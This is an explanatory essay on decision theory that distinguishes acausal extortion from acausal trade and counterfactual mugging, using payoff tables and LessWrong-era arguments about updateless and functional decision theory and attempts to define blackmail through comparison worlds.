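# Telling acausal extortion apart from acausal trade and counterfactual mugging

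## Three situations in which an agent pays and loses

In acausal extortion, one party demands something of another under threat of harm because it predicts that the other will comply. Since the extorter acts on a prediction, the two need never meet or communicate. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims, and people usually discuss it alongside two related situations. In acausal trade, two parties who cannot interact each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do likewise. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for a small sum if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent a large sum, but only if the agent would have paid on tails.

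In each situation, an agent that pays ends up poorer in at least one branch (one of the ways things could have gone, as judged before the agent observes anything). Many decision theorists still want an agent to pay the mugger and keep its side of the trade but refuse the extorter, and they have found it hard to say what justifies the different treatment. The debate took shape on LessWrong, a web forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. The *Timeline of decision theory* gives 19 March of that year as the date of Vladimir Nesov's post on counterfactual mugging, and 13 August as the date of Wei Dai's first account of a theory on which the agent pays.

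LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* defines blackmail as coercion by a threat to reveal information about someone. Extortion is the more general practice of threatening people to get something from them. Writers on acausal cases mostly ignore the difference, so a post with "blackmail" in its title is usually about extortion in general.

### How the decision theories choose

The theories in dispute all tell an agent to maximise expected utility, which means weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the act with the highest total. They differ on how the agent should imagine its possible acts. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor, right 99 percent of the time,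 predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box. Otherwise it is empty. The predictor has already left. Should the agent take only the opaque box or both?

An agent following causal decision theory picks the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Taking a box cannot fill or empty it, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever the probability that the opaque box is full. The causal agent therefore takes both and nearly always finds the opaque box empty.

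An agent that follows evidential decision theory picks the act that would be the best news. If it takes one box, the box is very probably full, and the expected gain is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both, the expected gain is only $11,000, so it takes one. The same reasoning loses it money in other cases. Suppose an honest predictor knows whether a house has termites, and sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is clean and the owner will pay, or the house is infested and the owner will not. An evidential owner who receives this letter pays, because paying would be strong evidence that the house is clean. But paying has no effect on whether there are termites, and anyone who knows how such an owner reasons can collect the money repeatedly.

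Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome, counting all of its effects, including its effect on a predictor's forecast. It takes one box because the forecast depends on the output, and it ignores the termite letter because the infestation does not depend on the output. Updateless decision theory is a related, older theory. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) set it out as a design for a program that can read its own source code. An evidential agent that has observed o takes the action a with the highest E(U | a, o), the utility it expects given both. In the later version described in LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an updateless agent finds the policy π with the highest E(U | π), judged by the beliefs it held before observing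 anything, and then does what π prescribes for o. The functional and updateless theories differ over how to work out what follows from a choice, but they give the same verdicts on the cases below.

Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by how much its followers end up with. Wolfgang Schwarz's review *On Functional Decision Theory* disputes this standard, using the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Taking both boxes guarantees the agent $1,000 more than taking one, so Schwarz considers it the rational choice, even though most people who choose this way leave with only $1,000. This dispute is partly about the word "rational", and the problem of extortion remains whichever standard one accepts. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that causal and evidential agents, who pay blackmailers, would themselves pay for a way to commit in advance to refusing. Similarly,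 LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging reports that people there disagree about whether to pay after the coin has landed, but mostly agree that one should commit to paying if one gets the chance. To make commitments against extortion, an agent must know which demands to commit to refusing.

### What it means to predict a choice

In these examples, a predictor works out what an agent's decision procedure yields for a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the predictor and the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though no signal passes between them. Someone who imagines one working calculator showing 3,159 instead should imagine the other showing 3,159 too. In the same way, an agent that wonders what would happen if it chose differently should imagine the prediction changing with its choice. A predictor with an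 imperfect model is like a calculator that sometimes errs, so its forecast is still tied to the agent's choice, but less closely. Coincidence creates no such tie. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, repainting one would not change the other's color.

A predictor can learn about an agent's policy, the rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might face, and may act on what that policy prescribes for a situation that never occurs. Wei Dai wrote the counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code. In one branch the program runs the agent's decision procedure, and in the other it runs the predictor's forecast of the same procedure on the same input, so a single output determines the payoff in both.

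Choosing a whole policy can also give better results than choosing each act separately. In an example from LessWrong's page on updateless decision theory, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that chooses separately for heads and tails may take $10 if it expects that it would have taken $10 on the other result. An agent that compares whole policies will choose to take $20 either way.

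### The three standard cases

The amounts below are in dollars that stand for utility, so that losing 200 is exactly twice as bad as losing 100.

The mugging uses the figures that Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, gave it. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, announces that it has tossed a fair coin, that the coin came up tails, and that it would like $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent that it predicted would hand over the $100 on tails. The agent hears of the game only now, too late to sign any contract, and it will never meet Omega again. Paying costs 100 and brings nothing, since the heads branch did not happen. Before the toss the two branches were equally likely, and a policy of paying was worth

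0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950,

while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Causal and evidential agents both refuse once they have seen tails. An evidential agent would have agreed at any time before learning the result. A causal agent would have agreed only before Omega examined it, because after that its decision can no longer cause Omega's forecast.

In an example of acausal trade, two parties live in separate worlds of equal weight. Each can produce something worth 300 to the other at a cost of 100 to itself, and does so only if it predicts that the other will. LessWrong's entry on acausal trade stresses that neither can rely on reputation, retaliation or an outside enforcer. Stuart Armstrong, in *“Fully” acausal trade*, distinguishes this from trade between people in neighbouring rooms, who will interact after they have chosen. If the other party's conduct is held fixed, paying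 costs an agent 100 and gains it nothing. As a policy, paying loses 100 in one world and gains 300 in the other, so its value is 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 300 = 100 if each world has a weight of one half. (Adding the two worlds without weights gives 200 and the same ranking.) An evidential agent may well pay, because its own payment is evidence that the other party pays too.

In the extortion case, an extorter threatens an agent with a harm of 10,000 unless it pays 1,000. The extorter predicts perfectly, makes the demand only of agents it predicts will pay, and would carry out the threat if an agent refused. An agent facing the demand loses 1,000 by paying and 10,000 by refusing. Before any demand is made, however, refusing is the better policy, because an agent with that policy never receives the demand and loses nothing, while an agent with a policy of paying receives it and loses 1,000.

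| Case | Pay, at the moment of choice | Refuse, at the moment of choice | Policy of paying, beforehand | Policy of refusing, beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | −100 | 0 | +4,950 | 0 |
| Acausal trade | −100 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Extortion | −1,000 | −10,000 | −1,000 | 0 |

Refusing the mugger is better by 100 ex post, after the agent knows which branch it is in, but paying is the better policy by 4,950 ex ante, before it knows. The trade follows the same pattern with a smaller margin. Extortion reverses the pattern. Paying is better by 9,000 once the demand has arrived, but refusing is the better policy by 1,000. An agent that goes by the two right-hand columns therefore pays the mugger, trades, and refuses the extorter, as most of the decision theorists in this debate wanted.

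### What the payoffs leave open

The last cell of the table is zero only if the extorter leaves refusers alone. Suppose instead that a payer receives the demand with probability p and a refuser with probability r. Paying then costs 1,000p on average and refusing costs 10,000r, so refusing is the better policy only if r is less than a tenth of p. If the extorter threatens everyone alike, r equals p and the updateless calculation favours paying, even though the demand may be identical to one from an extorter who leaves refusers alone.

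Yudkowsky and Soares work through a version with higher stakes. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret and cost both parties $1,000,000 unless the victim wires $1,000 within a day. Once the program runs, only payment can stop it, so the blackmailer starts it only for victims who she predicts will pay. Causal and evidential agents pay. A functional agent refuses, even if the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09 percent of the time, since refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. If the error rate is slightly above 0.1 percent, the agent pays. (The paper gives 0.011 percent as the rate at which it pays, but the arithmetic requires something like 0.11.) An agent would need to know its extorter very well to tell which side of that threshold the error rate is on.

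The sums of money don't distinguish the cases either. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to town if the agent will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She is very good at detecting lies, and being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The blackmail involves the same two figures, yet a functional agent pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer. It does so because a driver who foresees a refusal leaves the agent to die, while a blackmailer who foresees one leaves it alone.

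To get these answers, a functional agent needs a map of what depends on its own decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares supply this map as part of each problem, and they call constructing one from observation perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. An agent that receives a real demand isn't given a map, so it must work out for itself whether the sender would have left it alone if it were the kind of agent that refuses.

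The agent must also choose a policy with limited computing power. Even if only 100 different demands could arrive, and each allowed only a yes or a no, there would be 2^100 policies to compare, or about 10^30. Wei Dai described his algorithm as a brute-force search for simplicity and expected a real system to do something cleverer. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise concede that maximising over all possible actions is unrealistic for an agent with a full model of the world. A policy's value also depends on every party that might be predicting the agent. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, a second predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − q) and refusing is worth $10,000q, so paying is the better policy only if q is below about one third.

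An agent with limited means therefore needs a criterion that it can apply when a demand arrives, without a fresh calculation over all policies. The criterion should lead it to pay in the mugging and the trade and to refuse in the extortion. "Don't respond to blackmail" is the obvious candidate, but Nesov (2010), in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, asked what "blackmail" means. He wondered whether it is a fundamental concept of decision theory or only a class of situations that, like rudeness, provoke a protective human reaction. He noted that people have a notion of a default, in which nothing is done, and that they compare other plans with it and count some of them as harm. An artificial agent would need someone to define that default for it.

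## Paying when a coin chose the losing branch (2009)

Paying Omega is harder to justify than refusing an extorter. Refusing may lead extorters to leave the agent alone, but an agent that pays after the coin has landed tails gets nothing for its $100. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov ruled out the usual justifications for paying. He stipulated that there is no advance contract and no second meeting. He also made the coin deterministic and had it land tails in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some world. The agent therefore can't reason that half of its copies are collecting $10,000. Nesov asked whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit was "an example of winning".

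The forum judged a decision theory by whether it helped an agent win. Yudkowsky had used this test to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, arguing that a rational agent should do whatever leaves it richer, however odd the reasoning looks. But according to LessWrong's entry on the mugging, the same test can seem to favour keeping the $100, since the agent already knows that the coin did not land heads.

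Others had described similar problems earlier. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described a version by Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day, and the god gives a gold coin only to a traveller who would have given a beggar a penny. Von Korff's rule was to plan all one's future decisions to maximise expected utility now, and then stick to the plan, so his traveller gives the penny. He remarked that if this were the only way people could get food, they would see the generous doing well, and generosity would spread. In his book *Good and Real*, Gary Drescher argues that an agent in a variant of Newcomb's problem should pass up $1,000 even when the large box is empty.

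In July 2009 Yudkowsky included the mugging in a list of problems he could not solve. By then he had worked out, but not published, timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory that recommends taking one box and paying Parfit's driver. He thought it obvious that an agent should pay Omega. An agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them, so a theory that recommends refusing is not reflectively consistent, which means that its own followers would abandon it. But he admitted that he had no general theory that recommends paying. Once the agent has seen tails, it knows that it will not get the large sum, so the effect of its choice on Omega's forecast no longer seems to matter. Yudkowsky could say informally that the agent should decide as if it had not seen the coin, but he had no algorithm for determining what knowledge it should set aside.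 Answering the forum question *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, one respondent called the timeless theory underspecified and reported that Nesov thought one could set it up by hand to pay, which others doubted. Another thought the mugging was a good argument for preferring updateless decision theory.

That theory appeared the following month in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which uses the mugging as its first example. His agent never sets a branch's probability to zero because of what it observes. It ignores a branch only when its choice makes no difference there, and its choice on tails affects what happens on heads because the forecast depends on it. In everyday problems the agent behaves as if it had updated on its observations. Wei Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws balls one at a time while the agent states the probability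 that the next is red. After one red ball has been drawn, the best answer is 4/9, the same as for an agent that updates, because an answer given after a red ball affects only sequences of draws that begin with red. The two kinds of agent behave differently only where something in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another.

### Betting on the coin beforehand

The policy of paying is worth 4,950 before the toss, but that figure averages a gain and a loss, and an agent that sees tails gets only the loss. The forum member cousin_it found a way to turn the average into a certain gain. Suppose agents can bet on the coin at even odds before Omega tosses it. If an agent will refuse to pay Omega, it bets some amount X on heads. If it will pay, it bets X − 5,050 on heads, or the corresponding amount on tails if this number is negative.

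| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuser | X | −X |
| Payer | (X − 5,050) + 10,000 = X + 4,950 | −(X − 5,050) − 100 = −X + 4,950 |

By betting on the coin, the payer can finish 4,950 ahead of the refuser whichever way it lands. For example, if the refuser makes no bet, the payer can bet 5,050 on tails and finish with 4,950 in both branches, while the refuser finishes with nothing. The refuser can't do the same, because a bet at even odds moves money between branches without changing the total, which is 9,900 for the payer and zero for the refuser. So whatever the two bet, the payer finishes ahead in at least one branch.

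The obvious objection is that Nesov's agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed. If it knew early enough to place the bet, it could also commit itself to paying, and almost everyone already agreed that it should. The bet also doesn't remove the temptation to refuse on tails, since an agent that has just won $5,050 could still keep its $100. But an agent that would refuse loses $5,050 on heads and gets nothing from Omega. The argument therefore gives anyone who can still choose a policy a strong reason to choose paying, but it gives no new reason to an agent that learns of the game after the coin lands tails.

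### Garrabrant's card game

Some people distrust the mugging because Omega sounds like a swindler. Scott Garrabrant devised a game in which nobody asks the agent for anything. Player A receives a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Player B. B then names a probability p that the card is High. A loses p² dollars either way. B loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High, so B does best by naming the probability B believes. They play only once. B is very good at reasoning about how A thinks, but sits in another room and cannot read A's face.

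Suppose that A is holding the Low card. If A shows it, B names zero and A loses nothing. If A hides it, A loses something, so showing looks better. But if A is a player who would show a Low card, then a hidden card must be High, and on being dealt a High card A would lose a full dollar. If A hides both cards, B can only name one half, and A loses 25 cents each time. Over the two equally likely deals, showing the Low card costs 50 cents on average and hiding it costs 25. (LessWrong's entry states that A would do better on average by always showing, but that policy also costs 50 cents.)

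When A hides a Low card, A gives up 25 cents to save 75 cents in a deal that did not happen, just as an agent on tails gives up $100 for a payoff on heads. Garrabrant liked the example because A creates the mugging by trying to keep a secret. He also concluded that someone who will neither confirm nor deny something may have nothing important to hide.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

In another variant, which Chris Leong and cousin_it proposed independently, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that pays on both results always gains $9,900. An agent that cares only about the branch it is in, and treats what it would have done on the other result as fixed, refuses on both and gains nothing. The agent on heads and the agent on tails are like the players in a prisoner's dilemma,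 where each does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Leong concluded that one should evaluate whole policies rather than individual acts.

One critic replied that an agent can pay here without caring about branches that did not happen. Omega bases the reward on what the agent does on tails, which is closely tied to what it does on heads, so paying earns $10,000 in the actual world, much as taking one box does in Newcomb's problem. Paying the mugger earns nothing in the actual world, so it is consistent to pay in Leong's case and refuse in Nesov's. Leong agreed that his case does not commit anyone to paying the mugger, but he maintained that it counts against one principle some people use to justify refusing, that an agent should consider only branches consistent with what it knows. An agent that follows this principle in Leong's case ends up with nothing because it ignores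 how it would have acted on the other result. He added that blackmail also counts against the principle, because an agent wants to be the kind that never gets blackmailed.

Leong later tried to make the two choices less closely linked by having Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads. An agent that pays $100 might not pay $200, so it can no longer simply assume that it would make the same choice if the coin had landed the other way. How convincing the example is still depends on how one interprets it. A reader of *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a later version, thought that it might be no different from a demand for $1 under threat of $1 million in damage. The same reader thought the original looked like an ordinary offer of $10,000 for $100 that didn't involve counterfactual worlds.

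### Gains that go to a possible self

Abram Demski, in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, explains why someone might accept the updateless answer elsewhere and still refuse Omega. In what he calls all-upside cases, an agent that follows the policy that looked best beforehand does better in the situation where it decides. In mixed-upside cases, such as the mugging, the benefit goes to other possible selves that the deciding agent no longer believes in. Demski calls the claim that paying has the higher expected value "quite subjective", because it depends entirely on the agent's prior, its beliefs before observing anything. A theory can handle the all-upside cases without handling the mixed ones, and he suggests that an agent may need a separate mechanism for each. Refusing an extorter that never errs looks like an all-upside case, since no refuser ever receives the demand.

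Leong leans towards paying, but in December 2019 he set out the case for refusing. Defenders of paying often repeat that a refuser would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. The refuser agrees but considers this irrelevant. Defenders also say that the agent would have committed to paying if it had had the chance. But it had no chance and made no commitment, so the refuser sees no reason to act as though it had. Acting as if committed to one box works in Newcomb's problem because the agent discovers that it was in effect committed all along, and finds the money. An agent that refuses the mugger discovers that it was indeed uncommitted, and keeps its $100. An agent might still pay because it cares about its counterfactual selves, but Leong saw no reason why every agent must care about them. He argued that an agent could even enjoy hammer blows to the head, so it could surely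 be indifferent to selves that never existed. He also doubted that an argument good enough to make someone give up $100 would persuade them to submit to torture.

A defender of paying answered that we should judge a way of making decisions by the results we now expect from it. Before any mugging, an agent that maximises expected utility wants its future self to pay. If the future self then refuses, it has changed its mind without learning anything that the earlier self had failed to consider. It is sensible to set out for a shop and turn back on hearing that it is closed, but it would be strange to decide in advance to go even if it was closed and then turn back on learning that it was. This reply works best for future muggings, whereas Leong had asked about a mugging already under way. The defender conceded that no agent is perfect from the start, and that one might refuse a few muggers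 before settling on a policy of paying.

Another defence of paying relies on how Omega makes its forecast. If Omega simulates the agent, then the agent who sees tails may be the simulation, in which case its payment earns $10,000 for someone. But this makes the answer depend on the number of simulations. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails, offers only $100 on heads, and runs two simulations. The agent gives a probability of two thirds to being simulated, compares 2 × 100 with 101, and pays, even though this policy loses half a dollar per toss on average.

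Wei Dai considered an agent that cares about the other branch, but less than about its own. He imagined a mugging in which the agent pays $100 on tails and stands to gain only $101 on heads. The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 101 = $0.50, so a fully updateless agent pays. An agent that values a dollar in the other branch at w dollars in its own pays only if 101w is greater than 100, so it refuses unless w is above about 0.99. With Nesov's stakes, a w above 0.01 is enough. An agent can discount the other branch heavily and still pay Nesov's Omega, so the large prize may explain some of the readiness to pay. Wei Dai said he was forced to take this partial concern seriously because he saw problems in being fully updateless, particularly for an agent with selfish values.

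### Muggers who choose the coin

Later writers on extortion took up a feature of the mugging that these disputes do not affect. The coin lands tails half the time whatever the agent's policy is, so payers and refusers reach the losing branch equally often. An extorter, by contrast, may create that branch only for agents it expects to pay. A losing branch is exogenous if its probability does not depend on the agent's policy. Paying can be the better policy even if the coin is biased. If heads has probability h, paying is better when 10,000h > 100(1 − h), or h > 1/101.

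*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a post of July 2009, raises the question of where the agent gets its value for h, which is one half in Nesov's calculation. Omega supplies the figure, so the agent must trust both Omega's word and its way of choosing whom to approach. If Omega approaches the agent only after tails, but quietly pays the $10,000 into the agent's account after heads, the policy of paying is still worth $4,950. But a mugger could instead look through a record of old tosses, pick one that landed tails, and announce that it would have paid on heads. Had that toss landed heads, the mugger would have picked a different one. Such a mugger never pays out, so a policy of paying loses $100 each time one calls.

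On tails the two muggers may look exactly alike. If a fraction f of muggers play fairly and the rest pick a result they already know to be tails, the policy of paying is worth

4,950f − 100(1 − f)

per mugger, which is positive when f is above about 2 percent. With the stakes of 101 and 100, f would have to be above 99.5 percent. In neither case does the agent's own policy change the odds of tails, so the branch is still exogenous. That alone does not make paying worthwhile, because the agent also needs to give enough weight to a branch in which someone actually pays out.

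A mugger might also leave something out. One commenter on Yudkowsky's list used its stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000 and supposed that Omega tosses another coin first. If that coin lands one way, Omega plays the game as described. If it lands the other way, Omega steals $1,000,000 from anyone who would have paid. Paying is then worth

0.25 × 1,000,000 − 0.25 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = −250,250

and refusing is worth nothing. An agent on the losing side of the game hears the same request either way, and whether it should pay depends on how likely it thought the hidden half of the scheme was to begin with.

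The same difficulty arises when the mugger uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. In one version from LessWrong's entry, Omega reads out the 10,000th digit of pi, with odd counting as heads and even as tails. An agent that has not calculated the digit can give each result a probability of one half and pay. If the agent has already worked out that the digit is even, and judges its policies with that knowledge, it should refuse. Demski sees no clear point at which an agent should stop calculating and fix its policy. For example, if the bet is on whether a large number is prime, it is unclear how many quick primality tests the agent may run first. It will refuse every such bet if it knows too much, but it has to know enough to understand what it is betting on.

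In the discussion below *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a commenter described an Omega that says it would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4, and asks for $1 because it is not. The commenter first thought that the agent should set aside its own knowledge of primes and ask how Omega chose that question. Demski objected that some muggings are bad deals. He would not give up $10 for $1 million in a world he had always thought incredibly unlikely, merely because Omega thought it likely, and he called such an Omega "a cheapskate not worth dealing with". The commenter agreed, and added that an agent should also refuse an Omega that searches for complicated false statements, even if the agent cannot tell that they are false. Demski allowed an exception if Omega picks its statements by a process equally likely to produce true ones. An agent might then pay even when the statement is an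 obvious contradiction, because the policy does well on average.

The answer also depends on how much weight the prior gives to other kinds of predictor, such as No-mega, who rewards people for refusing. A respondent to *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* (UDT is updateless decision theory) thought that an updateless agent with a broad prior pays because muggers are more likely than anti-muggers. One argument for this uses a prior that halves a world's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. A description of No-mega must include both Omega's game and No-mega's response to it. If that takes 100 more bits, worlds with No-mega get 2^100 times less weight. Nesov instead objected that anyone who may add predictors at will can reverse the verdict in any thought experiment, including Newcomb's problem.

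None of this determines which prior an agent should start from. The defender who answered Leong pointed out that even an updateless agent refuses to pay if its prior includes the fact that the coin landed tails. Only a designer who knew the result and did not care about the other branch would have a motive to build such an agent. A causal agent that rewrites itself to be updateless judges the new policy by what it knows at that moment, and that knowledge determines which muggers it will pay afterward.

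## Comparing with a world where the target was never modeled (2010)

A coin puts the agent in the losing branch in the mugging, but in extortion another party does, and the agent might naturally complain that it would have been better off if that party had left it alone. Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* bases a definition on this complaint. The default is what happens if the blackmailer decides not to blackmail. Blackmail leaves the agent with two options that are both worse for it than the default, and the blackmailer gains from one of them. In normal bargaining, the default is worse for the agent than either option.

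In the standard extortion case, the agent loses either 1,000 or 10,000, and the default is zero. The same two figures can describe a favour. Suppose a flood is about to cost the agent 20,000. A neighbour offers to lend it free sandbags, which would halve the damage, or to bring a pump for 1,000, which would prevent the damage. The agent again loses either 1,000 or 10,000, but this time it is glad the neighbour came.

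Nesov's difficulty was that the agent chooses after the default has become impossible. If it looks only at the options it still has, it can't tell the extorter from the neighbour. An agent that always takes the better option gives in to every extorter, but one that always resists makes things as bad as it can for its trading partners, however much it loses by doing so. Nesov pointed out that without a default, someone who merely refrains from blowing up a car seems to have given the car's owner a present.

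One commenter replied that the default, in which nobody blackmails the agent, matters because the agent could have brought it about by convincingly committing never to pay. Nesov asked what formally distinguishes this from a world in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a joke deity, hands over $1,000, since neither world is actual. The commenter answered that a change in the agent's past mind would have led to the world without blackmail, but no such change would have produced the monster. Nesov did not dispute this as informal reasoning, but he wanted a formal account of why it works. Updateless decision theory supplies part of one, because it lets an agent give weight to branches that it knows did not happen. An agent that considers only branches consistent with what it knows gives the default no weight.

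SilasBarta, another commenter, compared the agent to an addict. An addict would most like not to be addicted, would next prefer to be addicted and take the drug, and would least like to be addicted and go without. At any given moment the addict prefers taking the drug to abstaining, but taking it prolongs the addiction. To get free, the addict needs something that leads them to abstain anyway. SilasBarta suggested that classifying a demand as blackmail similarly leads its target to refuse.

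Nesov's hypothesis was similar. He thought that "blackmail" might be how it feels when the mind recommends not cooperating, based on a calculation its owner doesn't understand. In that case, the rule "don't respond to blackmail" is of little help, because intuition has mostly made the decision by the time anyone applies it. Later in the discussion, he guessed that the calculation might be that an agent facing blackmail accepts a loss in the actual world to make that world less probable, which leaves more probability for better ones. Armstrong objected that this describes the blackmailer too. Someone who threatens to set off nuclear bombs also commits to a terrible act in one world, to make that world less likely and the world where the victim gives in more likely.

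### Four versions of the comparison

The replies to Nesov suggested a criterion that an agent might apply directly, which is to refuse any demand that would leave it worse off than if the other party had never modeled it. This comparison is easy to confuse with three others.

The most sweeping alternative is to imagine that the other party never existed. The philosopher David Gauthier uses something like this in his theory of bargaining, where people generally may not leave one another worse off than if they had never interacted. If the other party merely never modeled the agent, it still exists and acts as it would without any picture of the agent. MBlume, replying to Nesov, proposed a narrower change, in which the other party models the agent as unable to respond to incentives. A later forum commenter, who also wanted to replace the idea of a default, asked what the other party would have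 done if it had not thought a deal was possible.

In the three standard cases, all four comparison worlds leave the agent with zero if an "unresponsive" agent is one that never pays. The result then depends on when the agent makes the comparison. Ex post, an agent that has seen tails and pays Omega is 100 worse off than if Omega had never modeled it, so by this criterion it should refuse. It should also refuse the acausal trade if it counts only its own world, where it gives up 100 and receives nothing. Used this way, the criterion leads an agent to refuse all three demands, so it doesn't distinguish Omega from the extorter.

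Ex ante, a policy of paying is worth 4,950 in the mugging, 100 in the trade and −1,000 in the extortion. Only the last value is negative, so the agent pays in the first two cases and refuses in the third. Under the ex ante version, the agent also refuses a mugger who searches old records for a toss that landed tails, since a policy of paying him only loses money.

Nesov's definition can classify the mugging without this correction. An agent that refuses on tails is exactly at the default, so Omega is not blackmailing anyone. This removes one objection to paying, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to pay.

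The four comparison worlds give different answers in less tidy cases. Consider three invented ones:

- A racketeer's patrols keep thieves away from the whole street, which is worth 5,000 to the agent. He threatens it with a harm of 10,000 unless it pays 1,000, but he makes this threat only to people he predicts will pay.
- A friend who knows what the agent needs would give it a tool worth 500. Predicting that it would rather pay than go without, he asks for 400.
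- An extorter threatens everyone with a harm of 10,000 unless they pay 1,000, without modeling anybody.

The table gives the agent's position in each comparison world and what it should then do.

| Comparison world | Racketeer (payer ends with 4,000) | Friend (payer ends with 100) | Threat to everyone (payer ends with −1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other party never existed | 0, so pay | 0, so pay | 0, so refuse |
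| It never modeled the agent | 5,000, so refuse | 0, so pay | The threat still arrives, so pay |
| It thought the agent would never pay | 5,000, so refuse | 500, so refuse | −10,000, so pay |
| It thought no deal was possible with anyone | 5,000, so refuse | 500, so refuse | 0, so refuse |

An updateless agent refuses the racketeer and the friend, because an agent that refuses would still get the patrols and the tool for free. It pays the extorter who threatens everyone, because refusing would not have prevented the threat. Only the third row, MBlume's version, matches all these choices. If the agent compares with a world where the other party never existed, it pays the racketeer for patrols he would run anyway. If it compares with a world where the other party never modeled the agent, it correctly refuses the racketeer but pays the friend for a gift, because a friend who had never thought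 about the agent would not have known what it needed.

The last column bears on a worry raised by one of Nesov's readers. The reader reasoned that building a prison and putting someone in it is surely not the default, so refusing blackmail might mean ignoring the law. The reader's working rule was to refuse blackmail except from certain organisations, but this seemed "very ugly", especially as it was unclear which organisations to include. If a state punishes offenders without first predicting who will give in, it resembles the extorter who threatens everyone, and an agent using MBlume's version obeys it without needing a list of exceptions.

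### Agents that do not respond to incentives

The third row works only because it specifies what an unresponsive agent does, which MBlume had left unspecified. Will Sawin objected that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" is not a well-defined agent, and asked whether it would respond to a random number generator, subliminal messages or pie. Nesov asked which action counts as not responding, since the agent might give away $1,000 by default.

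An agent that always pays is as indifferent to incentives as one that never pays. If the extorter assumes its target always pays, it will demand the 1,000, and the comparison world is worth −1,000 instead of zero. An agent that actually pays is then no worse off than in the comparison world, so the criterion no longer implies that it should refuse.

The same problem came up in July 2013 in *Semi-open thread: blackmail*, a collection of borderline cases. In one, a builder agrees to make a car for £100. The contract doesn't mention the color, because black paint costs £1 and green paint £150, and the buyer assumes that nobody would use the green. The builder then commits to painting the car green, at a large loss, unless the buyer adds £10. One participant called this blackmail because the builder would have no motive to use green paint if the buyer were a rock. The reply was that defining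 a rock is much like defining the status quo. For example, if the buyer were an automated rock that answered every mention of green paint with an offer of £10, the builder would threaten it too.

Another case in the thread involves an actual rock. Two siblings live in the desert with their mother, who will die unless someone stays to shade her. Both want to leave, and one goes first, knowing the other will feel forced to stay. If the other sibling were a rock, the first would leave happily, since the rock would shade their mother. The departing sibling would get what they want even though a rock doesn't respond to incentives.

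One way to remove the ambiguity is to stipulate that the agent in the comparison world refuses. Yudkowsky did roughly this when *Duller blackmail definitions* (Armstrong, 2013) asked for a formal difference between threatening to publish someone's love letters and holding out for a good price. He answered that if publishing would leave the blackmailer worse off, the blackmailer would not bother in a world where the target ignores such threats.

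This repairs the definition but removes much of the criterion's appeal. The value of the comparison world is now the value of a policy of refusing, which is one of the two values an updateless agent has to compare anyway. An agent with limited resources wanted a test that would let it skip this calculation. It might still find "what would they have done if they knew I would refuse?" easier to answer than a general question about policies, but both questions require the same knowledge of the other party.

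### The drowning child

An example by Larks, another of Nesov's commenters, shows how much this knowledge matters. A child is drowning in a pond, and a bystander offers to pull the child out for $1,000. Larks thought this seemed like blackmail, even though the bystander threatens only to do nothing. People usually expect strangers to leave them alone, and count it as a threat when someone proposes to do worse than that, but at the pond they expect the bystander to help.

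MBlume applied the test about incentives. If Larks believed that nothing would make MBlume pay, Larks would presumably just save the child, so a demand for $1,000 from Larks would be blackmail. Clippy, the forum's imaginary AI that cares only about paperclips, would let the child drown, so the same demand from Clippy would be trade. MBlume noticed that this gives people a reason to make themselves cruel so that their threats look like offers. The test also works poorly for someone who simply enjoys blowing up cars.

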